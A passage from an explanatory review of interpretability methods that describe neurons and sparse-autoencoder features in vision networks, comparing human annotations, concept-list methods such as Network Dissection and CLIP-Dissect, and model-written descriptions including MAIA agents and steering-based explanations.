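CLIP is also one of the six models in the study. Its features rank third on plausibility when CLIP is the scorer but fifth when the scorer is BLIP, a different image-text model. The other main results depend less on the choice of scorer. With all six alternative scorers, ViT-B ranks above the four general-purpose models and SigLIP ranks last.

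Colin and colleagues acknowledge that this method can't establish whether a description captures the feature. They argue that a direct test isn't currently possible, because the models can't reliably determine whether a text matches one of their own features. But someone could test a description without giving it to the model, by collecting new images that fit it and recording whether the feature fires on them.

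### Same groups, different names

When two people describe a feature in different words, they may have seen different things or given different names to the same thing. *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues, 2018) separated these possibilities by having people sort images before naming them. The researchers added a small module to a network that classifies birds, which condensed 4,096 of the network's internal values into five units per species. For each of 12 species, five annotators received heatmaps of the units that contributed most to the network's decisions, without being told which unit each heatmap came from. They grouped the heatmaps that seemed to show the same thing, named the groups, and set aside any heatmaps they couldn't make sense of.

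The annotators largely agreed on which heatmaps they could name. The most common outcome was that all five named a heatmap, and the next most common was that none did. The researchers also compared how the annotators grouped the heatmaps, by matching each annotator's groups with every other annotator's. The matches covered 78% of the heatmaps that both people had sorted when each group could match only one of the other person's groups, and 91% when one person's group could match several.

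The names matched less well than the groups. Weighted by the number of heatmaps, matched groups had equivalent names 57% of the time and at least compatible names 98% of the time. Names counted as compatible if one covered part of the other, as with "wing" and "wing and eye". The contrast was greatest for the black-capped vireo, a small songbird, where the groups matched for 86% of heatmaps but the names were equivalent for only 35%. Someone comparing only the names would have concluded that these annotators saw different things.

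These figures probably overstate agreement somewhat. If two people each put nearly everything into one large group, their groups will match well whatever they saw. One annotator's whole explanation was "eye" for 88% of the vireo images, and Hamidi-Haines and colleagues do not correct for this. Bird parts also have everyday names, which many SAE features lack.

### Why people disagree

Some disagreement is only a matter of wording. In the bird study, even a single annotator varied, using "nose" for albatrosses and "beak" for auklets. Measuring agreement by meaning discounts some of these differences, and sorting the images first, as in the bird study, removes more of them.

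Differences in the level of detail are more serious. Two descriptions of one MILANNOTATIONS unit were "a peacock" and "peacock tail feathers". Both fit the pictures, but only the first predicts that the unit will fire on a peacock's head. Comparing BERTScore's precision $P$ and recall $R$ could help detect such cases. Every word of the shorter phrase has a close counterpart in the longer one, but not the other way round, so either $P$ or $R$ will be clearly higher. The combined score $F$ doesn't show this difference. Comparing $P$ and $R$ wouldn't help with "brown snakes" and "long, thin objects", because the more general phrase uses different words.

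People may also disagree because a unit has several meanings and each person has named a different one. In the bird study, only 48% to 58% of the named heatmaps had the most common name for their unit, depending on the annotator. Some of the other names differed only in detail, such as "eye" and "head", but a single name per unit would still have missed a lot. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* describes an SAE feature whose meaning seems to shift with its activation. Synthetic images that activate it moderately show the green surface and white lines of a tennis court, while those that activate it strongly show a tennis ball. People who saw different parts of this range would disagree, though each would be partly right. Researchers could detect such cases by asking for a separate description of each image, or at least by letting people give more than one answer.

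The effect of expertise is harder to assess because none of these studies compared experts' free descriptions with lay people's. A lack of expertise can even raise agreement. If a unit responded to one kind of shadow on the lung, ten lay people might all write "chest X-ray" while two radiologists disagreed about the shadow. The lay people would then have the higher agreement score, even though their descriptions were less informative.

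Carelessness can also raise or lower the score. Random answers lower it, but hurried workers who all fall back on "animals" raise it. At eight cents per description, some haste is likely, and Hernandez and colleagues accept that their annotations may be noisy. About one in seven of the people Colin and colleagues recruited were not included in the analysis. Even some of the five bird annotators ignored an instruction not to create groups for only one or two images. Attention checks catch some carelessness, and asking the same person to describe a unit twice would reveal more.

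Raters also differ in how readily they see a pattern, most clearly in the blinded ratings of synthetic images from *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, mentioned earlier. The four people and two AI models (GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite) saw four images at a time, wrote down what the images had in common and rated how clear it was from 1 (not really visible) to 4 (very clear). The table gives the average ratings for MACO, which also produced the synthetic images for Colin and colleagues, and for EnergyDPS, the paper's new method.

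| Rater | MACO | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2.77 | 2.90 |
| Person 2 | 1.97 | 2.31 |
| Person 3 | 1.02 | 3.57 |
| Person 4 | 2.31 | 2.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.90 |
| Gemini-3-flash-lite | 2.57 | 3.09 |

The third person saw almost nothing in common in any of the MACO images, while the first found them nearly as clear as the EnergyDPS images. All six raters preferred EnergyDPS, so the ranking of these two methods is fairly reliable. The size of the advantage is unreliable because it ranges from 0.13 to 2.55 points among the four people.

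The paper also measures how much the written descriptions differ by converting them to vectors with CLIP and calculating their variance. EnergyDPS has the lowest variance, at 0.25, compared with 0.29 for MACO. But the calculation weights each description by the clarity rating its rater gave, so raters who saw no pattern have little influence. The variance therefore understates disagreement about whether there was anything to describe. It also combines descriptions from people and AI models, so it doesn't measure how well the people agreed with one another.

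A single agreement score can't distinguish between these causes. Three people could score 0.2 because they saw the same beak but described it in different words, or because they saw different things.

### Agreement without accuracy, and the reverse

In all four studies, everyone who described a given unit saw the same images. Their descriptions are therefore not independent evidence, and people can agree on a wrong answer, like the three in the earlier example who all wrote "animal" for a unit that fires on pets. Agreement would be more informative if each person saw a different sample of activating images, because a coincidence in one sample would be less likely to recur in the others. A bias throughout the dataset would still mislead everyone in the same way.

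People can disagree about a feature and still describe it accurately. Hernandez and colleagues found a unit that responds to both dog faces and cupcakes, and MILAN's description of it left out the cupcakes. If one person wrote "dog faces" and another wrote "cupcakes", their agreement score would be near its minimum, but each would be right about some of the images. Combining their answers would give a better description than either one alone. A single expert can also be right when everyone else agrees on a vaguer description.

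Disagreement is still informative once researchers have ruled out differences in wording and detail. If one person says that a unit responds only to tails and another says only to wings, at least one of them is wrong. Such conflicts therefore limit the average accuracy of a set of descriptions, but agreement doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, because people can agree on a wrong description. To find out whether either person is right, researchers have to check the unit's activation on images that neither has seen.

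## How do programs choose a description from a list of concepts?

A program can check a candidate description against tens of thousands of images, far more than any person will look at. The earliest automatic methods start from a list of concepts, score each one against a unit's activations across a whole dataset, and return the concept with the highest score. They differ mainly in how they calculate the score and how they determine which images contain a concept.

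### Overlap with labelled pixels

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compared heatmaps with outlines that people had drawn. It merged several datasets into one called Broden, which covers 584 kinds of object, 468 scenes, 234 object parts, and smaller numbers of materials, textures and colours. Broden records exactly which pixels show most of these concepts.

For each unit, the program finds the threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all images. It enlarges the unit's coarse activation map to the size of the image and marks every pixel above the threshold. Let $M(x)$ be the marked pixels in image $x$, and $L_c(x)$ the pixels labelled with concept $c$. The score is their *intersection over union*:

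$$\mathrm{IoU}_c = \frac{\sum_x |M(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

If the unit's masks cover 1,000 pixels in total, the label "grass" covers 3,000, and 500 pixels are in both, the score is 500/3,500, or 0.14. The score is lower when the masks cover pixels that aren't labelled "grass" or miss pixels that are. The program returns the concept with the highest score, and Bau and colleagues count the unit as a detector of that concept if the score is above 0.04.

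The threshold makes high scores impossible for common concepts, so that cutoff is stricter than it looks. If the masks cover 0.5% of all pixels and grass covers 5%, the score can't exceed 0.10, even if every marked pixel shows grass. The method therefore favours concepts that cover about as many pixels as the masks do.

It typically errs by returning the nearest label in Broden. For a unit that people described as "windows", it returned the texture "chequered". Different units also often get the same label. For example, "pool table" was the best single label for 15 of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier.

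### Formulas such as "water OR river"

That last figure comes from *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020), which kept the masks and the score but let the program combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. For example, "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" covers every pixel labelled as water or river except the blue ones. There are too many formulas to try them all, so the program uses *beam search*. It keeps the ten best single concepts, extends each with every other concept in turn, keeps the ten best results, and repeats until the formulas reach a set length.

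Network Dissection labeled one unit "bullring", with a score of 0.05. A formula of ten concepts raised the score to 0.17. The formula includes volleyball courts, baseball fields and tennis courts but excludes football fields, so a reader can tell that the unit responds to most sports fields. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% fired for at least some unrelated things.

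The formulas can also make a simple unit look complicated. One unit's formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". Mu and Andreas concluded from the images that the unit detects vertical rails, which Broden has no label for. Someone who read only the formula would probably think the unit was polysemantic.

Beam search can miss the best formula because it drops concepts that score poorly at first, even if they would do well in a later combination. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed a search that avoids this. It calculates an upper limit on the score any extension of a partial formula could reach, and discards the partial formula only if that limit is too low. They found that when concepts overlapped, 10% to 40% of the formulas from beam search were not the best available. However, a formula with a slightly higher score isn't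 necessarily more helpful to a reader.

### Ranking images by activation

Outlining objects is expensive, and both of these methods work mainly for convolutional networks. INVERT, which Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, only needs to know whether each image contains a concept. It uses one activation per image, $f(x)$, and looks for the concept whose images the unit ranks highest. If $X_c$ is the set of images with the concept and $X_{\bar c}$ the set without it, the score is

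$$\mathrm{AUC}_c = \frac{1}{|X_c|\,|X_{\bar c}|}\sum_{x \in X_{\bar c}}\ \sum_{y \in X_c} \mathbb{1}[f(x) < f(y)].$$

INVERT pairs images that have a concept with images that don't, and scores the concept by the share of pairs in which the image that has it produces the higher activation. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. INVERT can also combine concepts into logical formulas by beam search. It is faster than Mu and Andreas's program because it processes one yes-or-no label per image instead of a mask.

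INVERT tends to choose concepts that are too narrow. For a unit in the classifier ResNet-18, the best formula of three concepts was "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck", with a score of 0.96. When Bykov and colleagues required the formula to cover at least 1% of the images, INVERT returned a broader one about public transport and motor vehicles other than cars, and the score fell to 0.82.

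Even with a score of 0.96, most of the images that activate the unit as strongly as a typical truck image could show something else. The three truck classes make up only 150 of the 50,000 images, and the score means that, on average, about 4% of the other images, or roughly 2,000, activate the unit more than a truck image does.

### Matching words to images with CLIP

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) needs no labelled images because it uses CLIP, a pair of networks trained on a very large number of images with captions. One network turns an image into a vector, and the other does the same for a text. Training moves each image's vector closer to that of its own caption and away from those of other captions, so the similarity between the vectors of any image and any text indicates how well the text fits the image.

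CLIP-Dissect computes the similarity of every image to every word on a list, such as the 20,000 most common English words. It then records the unit's average activation on each image and looks for the word that best fits the images with high activations. The score for a word $t$ is

$$\sum_x \log\bigl(1 - w_x\,(1 - p(t \mid x))\bigr) - \log p(t).$$

Here $p(t \mid x)$ is the probability CLIP assigns to the word for image $x$, among the words in the list. The weight $w_x$ falls from 0.998 for the image with the highest activation to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for all others. Because the weights are below 1, an image that doesn't fit the word lowers the score a lot but can't rule the word out by itself. The last term lowers the score of words that fit the top images of most units in the layer.

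The choice of score strongly affects accuracy. Oikarinen and Weng compared scores on the output units of the classifier ResNet-50, where the right answer is the name of the class. When the list consisted of the class names, this score picked the right one for 95% of units, while plain cosine similarity over all images did so for 16%. Output units are probably easier to name than units deeper inside the network. CLIP-Dissect also took under four minutes to label five layers of ResNet-50, while Network Dissection took more than four hours.

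The program's typical error is to name an object that usually has the property a unit detects, instead of the property itself. It described one unit as "zebra" when the unit probably detects stripes, and another as "underwater" when it probably detects blue. The program also does not consider where in the image a unit fires, and it missed a unit that responds to white backgrounds.

CLIP-Dissect can name things that none of the images show. Using an image collection without any dogs, it found the right breed for 46 of the 118 output units that stand for dog breeds. This is useful when suitable images are scarce, but a description found this way depends entirely on CLIP's similarity scores, and nobody can check it without collecting images of the breed.

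### Weighted sums over the whole range

CLIP-Dissect uses only the top 100 images for each unit. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) set the units of ResNet-50 to zero one at a time and measured how much the network's accuracy and error changed on each of 50,000 images. On average, the top 100 images accounted for only 1.5% of a unit's total effect, and the top 10% of images for 31%. A description that fits only the top images therefore leaves most of a unit's effect unexplained.

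Their method, Linear Explanations, predicts the activation on every image with a weighted sum of concepts:

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i\, P(c_i \mid x).$$

$P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that image $x$ contains concept $c_i$. It comes from human labels or from SigLIP, a newer model similar to CLIP, whose outputs Oikarinen and Weng adjusted to match human labels. The program first chooses weights for the whole list by minimizing the squared difference between $s(x)$ and the real activation, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. It then builds a short description by adding one concept at a time, starting from those with the largest weights. It stops at ten concepts, or earlier if no addition raises the correlation with the real activations by more than 0.02.

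A weighted sum can't express a condition. The grass neuron described earlier fires on grass only when there are animals nearby. If "grass" and "animal" both have positive weights, the sum wrongly predicts some activation for an empty lawn. A formula over pixels doesn't describe this neuron well either, because no pixel is labelled as both grass and sheep, so "grass AND sheep" matches no pixels. INVERT labels whole images, so it could use that formula, but the formula wouldn't show that the neuron fires on the grass and not on the sheep.

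### One unit described in three ways

One unit in a late layer of ResNet-50 shows how much the form of a description matters. Network Dissection labelled it "hand" and CLIP-Dissect labelled it "lobster". Linear Explanations, using human labels, described it as 2.45 × decapod crustacean + 1.30 × wind instrument + 0.47 (decapod crustaceans include crabs and lobsters). Oikarinen and Weng don't give a logical formula for this unit, but the obvious one would be "crustacean OR wind instrument". The table shows what each description predicts for three new photographs.

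| Description | Crab | Flute | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lobster" | Doesn't fire | Doesn't fire | Doesn't fire |
| "Crustacean OR wind instrument" | Fires | Fires | Doesn't fire |
| Weighted sum | 2.92 | 1.77 | 0.47 |

The single word is the easiest to read and search for, but it misses the instruments. The formula includes both crustaceans and instruments and is still easy to read, but it doesn't show that crustaceans activate the unit more. The weighted sum does show this, but its numbers mean little to someone who doesn't know the unit's usual range. It also underestimates the unit's highest activations, because its weights reflect the average crustacean image. Those activations are above 5.9, about twice what the sum predicts for a crab.

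All three descriptions could also be wrong. Fingers on a flute and the legs of a crab are both rows of thin, jointed shapes. If the unit responds to such rows, it has a single meaning that wasn't on the list, like the unit for vertical rails.

An OR formula is less complete when a unit's meanings appear at different activation levels. Another unit in the same layer fires most strongly on snow and skiing, and more weakly on dogs. A formula based on the top 0.5% of activations would probably list several kinds of snow equipment and no dogs. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) addresses this by dividing the activations into five ranges and finding a formula for each. With three concepts per formula, that makes 15 per unit, which Oikarinen and Weng consider hard to understand.

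### How much does a longer description add?

With most of these methods, longer descriptions fit better, but the gains shrink quickly. INVERT is an exception, because a single class usually scores highest unless the description must cover a minimum share of the images. In Mu and Andreas's scene classifier, the average overlap score rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten, and barely increased after that. For some units, the extra concepts barely raised the score. For example, the formula "fireplace OR buffet OR pulpit" scored 0.058, and extending it to ten concepts, mostly by excluding places such as churches and wet bars, raised the score to 0.060.

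Part of any such gain is automatic, because a program that may use up to ten concepts can still choose the best single concept. An exhaustive search would therefore never score lower with a higher limit. The overlap scores also come from the same images that the program searched, so some of the added concepts may match coincidences in those images. These scores don't measure accuracy as defined earlier, which requires new images.

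Linear Explanations offers better evidence, because Oikarinen and Weng set aside 20% of the images for testing. They scored each description by the correlation between predicted and real activations, using a second SigLIP model to judge which concepts each image contains. On ResNet-50, the average correlation was 0.355 for descriptions with exactly four concepts, 0.377 for those with five, and 0.187 for CLIP-Dissect's single words. The methods differ in more than description length, since CLIP-Dissect doesn't try to fit the whole range of activations. A correlation of 0.377 also leaves about 86% of the variation in a unit's activation unexplained.

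Longer descriptions help tell units apart. In Mu and Andreas's study, only 42% of labels belonged to a single unit when each unit was given one concept, compared with 97% when each was given up to three. Two or three concepts may therefore be a good compromise for searching through descriptions, but predicting activations requires more. Some units also need fewer concepts than others. Linear Explanations used fewer than two on average for units in a vision transformer, but more than seven for units in an older convolutional network. However, a short description isn't always a good sign, because the program also stops early when nothing on the list fits.

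### When the right concept is missing

A method of this kind can only return concepts on its list, and one of them will always match best, even if the right concept is missing. When Bykov and colleagues gave INVERT a list of only ImageNet's classes and broader categories, it labelled a unit in ResNet-18 "African chameleon". They corrected the label only because they already knew that ImageNet classifiers tend to rely on Chinese watermarks. They added 50 images with Chinese text and 50 with Latin text, and the label changed to "Chinese text", with a score of 0.99.

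A minimum score gives some protection. Bau and colleagues tested their cutoff by replacing the 256 units in one layer of a network with random mixtures of those units, which together carry the same information. The number of different concepts that passed fell by 80%, so not just any direction in the network gets a passing score. INVERT adds a significance test, but such a test needs to correct for the number of labels tried. Without that correction, about 74 of 1,473 labels would pass at the usual 5% level for a unit unrelated to any of them.

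A description can also score highly on a dataset without helping to explain the model. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, studied a classifier of bird species. People had not outlined suitable concepts in the bird photographs, so the older methods had to use a dataset of everyday scenes. On that dataset, "pool table" had an overlap score of 0.33, which is very high for this measure, even though pool tables are irrelevant to classifying birds.

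Their own method uses a segmentation model, which can outline anything a user names, to create masks for the bird photographs. The user still has to supply the list but can now extend it with little effort. For example, one unit in a scene classifier had a formula about brand names because the list had no word for a shop. La Rosa and Gilpin looked at where the unit fired, added "shop" and "window shop", and got a formula with a higher score. The search leaves out irrelevant suggestions. Adding words indiscriminately works less well. Linear Explanations got slightly lower correlations using 20,000 common words than using about 8,400 concepts that included the class names.

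### Answers with a defined meaning

These methods are limited, but anyone can test the descriptions they produce. The formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" picks out a definite set of pixels in any labelled image, so its recall and precision can be calculated by counting pixels, whereas readers may disagree about what "long, thin objects" covers. The formula can also be used to predict how a network will respond to an edited image. Mu and Andreas found that the unit with this formula contributed strongly to the class "swimming hole". When they coloured the water blue in a picture of a swimming hole, several networks classified it as "grotto" instead. They picked such examples by hand, so the result doesn't show how often such predictions succeed.

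A concept's meaning is only as definite as the labels that define it. La Rosa and Gilpin compared formulas based on human outlines with formulas based on a segmentation model's outlines, using the same network, images and concept list. For the highest activations, the average scores were close (0.070 and 0.079), but the two sets of formulas shared only 56% of their concepts. For example, one unit's description changed from "CD player" to "video player". With CLIP-Dissect, a word means whatever CLIP associates with it, which is harder to inspect than a set of outlines.

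## How do models write descriptions in their own words?

The program labeled the unit for vertical rails "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" because its list had no better concept. A program that composes its own phrases isn't limited to a list, but its phrases may be imprecise, and a fluent sentence can sound right even when it's wrong. Such programs differ mainly in the evidence they use. Some use highlighted photographs or captions, some run experiments, and one method changes the activations of the model that writes the description.

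### Phrases that fit this unit and few others

MILAN, the program from *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, starts from the set of inputs on which a unit's activation $f(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\eta$:

$$E = \{x : f(x) > \eta\}.$$

For a channel in a convolutional network, each $x$ is a patch of an image, as large as the area that can affect the channel at one position. Nobody can list every possible patch, so Hernandez and colleagues use the 15 top-activating images, with the active regions marked, as a stand-in for $E$. MILAN then looks for the phrase $d$ with the highest *pointwise mutual information* with these regions:

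$$\mathrm{pmi}(d; E) = \log p(d \mid E) - \log p(d).$$

The first term contains the probability that a person who saw the regions would describe them as $d$. The second contains the probability that a person would use $d$ regardless of the unit. "Animals" may have a high probability given the regions, but people also write it for many other units, so the second term penalizes it heavily. "Legs of animals" is rarer, so its penalty is smaller.

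Bayes' rule also shows why this favours specific text. The same difference equals $\log p(E \mid d) - \log p(E)$, and $p(E)$ is the same for every phrase, so MILAN searches for the phrase that makes these regions most probable. "Animals" could also describe heads, fur and whole bodies, so it makes regions that show legs less probable than a phrase about legs would.

Hernandez and colleagues trained two networks to estimate the probabilities, using MILANNOTATIONS, the crowd workers' descriptions discussed earlier. One is an image-captioning network adapted to take a set of marked regions instead of a single picture. The other is a small language model trained only on the text of the descriptions. Ordinary caption datasets would not have worked because each caption describes one whole scene, not what regions from 15 images have in common.

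Subtracting the full $\log p(d)$ produces clumsy text, because it penalizes common words such as "the". Hernandez and colleagues therefore multiply this second term by 0.2, and choose only among 50 phrases to which the captioning network gives a high probability. Suppose that "animals" has a probability of 10% given the regions and "legs of animals" 6%, and that people use "animals" 50 times as often overall. Without the second term, "animals" wins. With the full term, "legs of animals" gains a factor of 50 over "animals", so it would win with any probability above 0.2%, even if it hardly fitted the images. With the weight of 0.2, it gains a factor of only $50^{0.2}$, or about 2.2, which is enough to win at 6% but not at 4%.

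MILAN can describe things that were on none of the earlier lists, such as "splashes of water" or the top boundaries of horizontal objects. It does better when the new network is more like the ones it was trained on. Hernandez and colleagues measured this with BERTScore, which reflects how similar MILAN's descriptions are to the workers', not how accurate they are. The score was about 0.5 when they trained MILAN on some of BigGAN's units and tested it on others, and 0.34 when they trained it only on classifiers and tested it on BigGAN.

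MILAN wrongly described brass instruments as noodle dishes and sometimes gave vague descriptions like "similar color patterns". In other cases, it described the surroundings of the highlighted regions instead of the regions themselves, which much larger models also do.

### Captions, a summary and a test

Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, object that MILAN was trained on human descriptions of only about 20,000 units, which makes it unreliable on units unlike those. It also can't easily benefit from better general-purpose models. Their method, Describe-and-Dissect, connects three existing models without further training.

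The method first crops the top-activating images around the places where the unit fires and adds the crops to the image collection. Crops that activate the unit strongly can join whole photographs among the top images, so the method can pick up both small details and whole scenes. An image-captioning model, BLIP, then captions each top image, and GPT-3.5 Turbo proposes five descriptions of what most of the captions share.

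The last step chooses among the five candidates by testing them on generated images. Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, makes ten images for each candidate. The method runs all 50 through the network under study and ranks them by the unit's activation. It scores each candidate by how high its five best images rank, and multiplies this by the CLIP similarity between the candidate's images and the unit's original top images. If the captions all mention both sharks and water, and the candidates include both a shark and an empty sea, the images of each can show which of the two matters to the unit.

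This test is the most valuable part of the method, and Bai and colleagues point out that it would also work for choosing between the best few answers of Network Dissection, MILAN or CLIP-Dissect. But like the methods that choose from a list, it can't help if every candidate is wrong. The captions are a weaker part of the method because GPT-3.5 Turbo never receives the images. If BLIP writes "a sheep standing in a field" ten times, nothing in the text suggests that the unit might respond to the texture of the grass. The crops help only when the unit fires in a small region. In a crowd study, people chose Describe-and-Dissect's description as the best more than twice as often as the strongest competitor's, so the combination does produce convincing text.

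*Letting the neural code speak* (2026) uses a similar sequence of captions, summary and generated images for real neurons in the visual cortex of macaques. It tests the descriptions on a "digital twin", a model of how the neurons respond. One difference worth copying is that the language model receives descriptions of the images that suppress a neuron most as well as those that excite it most. The suppressing images provide evidence about what the neuron does not respond to.

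### An agent that revises its guess

MAIA, first presented in 2024, can run many experiments, each of which can depend on the results of the last, while Describe-and-Dissect runs only one. MAIA is an agent built on a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. The model writes short programs, a computer runs them, and the results become input for the model's next step.

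*AnyBottle* (2026) uses MAIA to label SAE features and includes the instructions given to the agent. MAIA can retrieve a unit's top-activating images, generate new images from a text prompt, edit existing ones, and obtain the unit's activation and heatmap for any image. It is instructed to run experiments of one to three prompts or edits at a time and to update its hypotheses after each result. It returns a description and a short label when it is confident, and must conclude after 25 rounds even if it is not.

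This could help with the grass neuron. If MAIA guessed "grass" and generated an empty lawn, the low activation could lead it to test whether the animal matters too, for example by editing the lawn under a sheep into sand. None of the earlier programs would have tried the empty lawn unless "grass" was one of the candidates, and even then they would not have used the low activation to form a better description.

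Once an agent has settled on "grass", it may also choose experiments that are bound to confirm this, or explain away a result that doesn't fit. MAIA can therefore pass images to a fresh copy of the model, which has no record of the earlier experiments, and ask it what the images have in common. MAIA's developers still found that it needed human guidance to avoid confirmation bias and conclusions from too few images. That version used GPT-4V, which is now very old. SAIA, a later version presented in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), can use newer models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It can also spread an experiment over several blocks of code and reuse results from earlier blocks, which MAIA originally could not.

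Image editing adds its own errors. If the editing model turns the lawn into sand but also blurs the sheep, a drop in activation could come from either change. The agent can look at the edited image but may not notice the blur. Generating dozens of rounds of images per feature also takes a lot of compute for an SAE with thousands of features, so most researchers use a simpler method.

### Showing a model the top-activating images

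The usual way to describe an SAE feature in a vision model is to show a vision-language model the images that most activate the feature and ask what they have in common. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) helped establish this practice in *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*. They trained an SAE with 131,072 features on one layer of the vision-language model LLaVA-NeXT-8B and had the larger LLaVA-OV-72B describe 5,000 of those features.

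For each feature, they averaged the activation over the 576 patches of an image, ranked about 46,700 images by this average, and kept the top five. They blacked out the patches where the feature was not strongly active, so that LLaVA-OV-72B, which wrote the explanations, received only the relevant parts. It could also answer that it was "unable to produce explanations" if it found no common pattern. This option is useful because a model that must always give a description will give one even for a feature with no clear meaning.

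Two experts checked 60 of the descriptions against the active regions, and 75% of their verdicts were favourable. The descriptions also matched the regions much better than chance on automatic measures. But Zhang and colleagues calculated the automatic scores on the same five images the explainer had received, so those scores measure plausibility, not accuracy.

Some researchers try to avoid labelling visual features. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, start from a language model whose SAE features already have text-based labels. They train the component that passes visual information to the language model so that images activate these existing features. This training tripled the rate at which the most active text labels matched something in the image. The method doesn't explain the features of an unmodified vision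 model, because the training changes how visual information is represented. It also assumes that a label written for text still holds when an image activates the feature. Kravets and colleagues support this assumption by removing or replacing specific objects in the model's perception of a scene.

### Adding a feature to a blank image

Ferrando and colleagues replace the photographs with an intervention. A vision-language model consists of a vision encoder, which turns an image into activations, and a language model, which reads the encoder's output and writes text. Their method, called steering, gives the encoder a plain white image and adds the feature's direction to the activations $h$ at every position of one layer:

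$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, W_{dec}[i,:].$$

Here $W_{dec}[i,:]$ is the SAE decoder row for feature $i$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength, which was chosen using 500 features. The language model is then asked to describe the element highlighted in the image in one sentence. Since the image is blank, anything specific in the answer should come from the feature. Black images and random noise gave similar results.

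The method doesn't need a collection of photographs, and processing one blank image takes roughly a fifth of the computation needed to process five photographs. But it needs a language model that can read the encoder's output, so it doesn't work directly on a standalone vision model.

Ferrando and colleagues also tested a hybrid, which shows the language model the five top-activating images and adds the feature's direction while the encoder processes them. They compared the methods on features from the middle layers of the Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B encoders. Each encoder's own language model served as the explainer, and Gemma 3's has 27 billion parameters. They showed the top images either with masks, which hide every patch where the feature is inactive, or with heatmaps, which tint the active patches green and leave the rest visible.

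The table gives four scores. Overlap compares the area where a feature fires with the area that a segmentation model marks when given the description. The ranking score is the chance that an image generated from the description activates the feature more than a random photograph does. The third score is the feature's average activation on the generated images, and the fourth is the CLIP similarity between the description and the active regions. All photographs used for scoring were new to the explainer.

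| Encoder and method | Overlap | Ranking | Activation | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 3** | | | | |
| Steering | 0.211 | 0.675 | 0.324 | 0.186 |
| Top images, masks | 0.211 | 0.723 | 0.330 | 0.190 |
| Top images, heatmaps | 0.198 | 0.791 | 0.364 | 0.187 |
| Hybrid, masks | 0.216 | 0.788 | 0.461 | 0.193 |
| Hybrid, heatmaps | 0.203 | 0.838 | 0.505 | 0.189 |
| **InternVL3** | | | | |
| Steering | 0.220 | 0.655 | 0.141 | 0.191 |
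| Top images, masks | 0.224 | 0.768 | 0.187 | 0.199 |
| Top images, heatmaps | 0.201 | 0.775 | 0.183 | 0.187 |
| Hybrid, masks | 0.228 | 0.823 | 0.254 | 0.199 |
| Hybrid, heatmaps | 0.203 | 0.833 | 0.252 | 0.191 |

On the two scores that use generated images, steering alone is clearly the weakest method and the hybrid is the strongest. Adding the direction takes almost no extra computation once the top images are available. In a later layer of Gemma 3's encoder, however, steering alone had the highest overlap (0.204, compared with 0.196 for the hybrid with masks and 0.183 with heatmaps), so Ferrando and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they say that the hybrid is best on every measure for every layer and model they tested. The hybrid kept its advantage on generated images in that layer.

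Steering may score worse partly because all four scores measure whether a description matches the inputs that activate a feature, while steering reveals what the language model reports when the feature is active. In the language-model study by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, descriptions derived from a feature's effects were also worse at predicting which inputs activate it. A stronger explainer might narrow the gap, since steering improved when Ferrando and colleagues replaced Gemma 3's language model with larger versions, from 4 to 12 to 27 billion parameters.

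### Does the answer come from the feature?

A language model will usually say something when asked about a highlighted element, even when nothing is highlighted. Ferrando and colleagues therefore ran two controls on 1,000 features from Gemma 3. In one, they added a random direction of the same length as the feature's own, and in the other, the direction of a different feature chosen at random.

| Direction added | Overlap | Ranking | Activation | CLIP |
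|---|---|---|---|---|
| The feature's own | 0.204 | 0.691 | 0.353 | 0.186 |
| Random | 0.149 | 0.439 | 0.008 | 0.179 |
| Another feature's | 0.138 | 0.448 | 0.008 | 0.161 |

Images generated from the control descriptions hardly activated the feature, so steering does extract information about the specific feature. The controls also provide a baseline for the other scores. A description unrelated to the feature still gets an overlap of about 0.14, so the differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between the real methods look larger than they would on a scale that starts at zero. The CLIP scores are even closer together, with a random direction scoring 0.179 and the best method on Gemma 3's middle layer scoring 0.193.

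As a further control, Ferrando and colleagues gave the models the blank image and the same prompt without adding any direction. The two smaller versions of Gemma 3 correctly described blank white space, but the largest, which writes the best steering descriptions, described a stylized bird in flight. The prompt probably encourages such inventions, since it states that the image highlights an element and, unlike the procedure of Zhang and colleagues, gives the model no way to decline. If a feature has little effect on the language model, its steering description could also be invented. A simple precaution would be to discard any description that closely resembles what the model writes with no feature added.

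Steering is more useful as a check on top-image descriptions. Ferrando and colleagues measured how similar each feature's steering description was to its top-image description. For both encoders, the top-image description tended to score higher on generated images when the two were more alike. The two methods use different evidence, so their agreement is more informative than if both had used the same images. They aren't fully independent, however, because the same language model writes both descriptions and may reuse the same phrases.

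Steering also identifies simpler visual properties that objects tend to obscure in photographs. Steering produced descriptions of one feature as a blurred background that creates a sense of depth, and of another as converging lines that create perspective. Other researchers had thought such features were unique to DINOv2, although Ferrando and colleagues call their two examples anecdotal.

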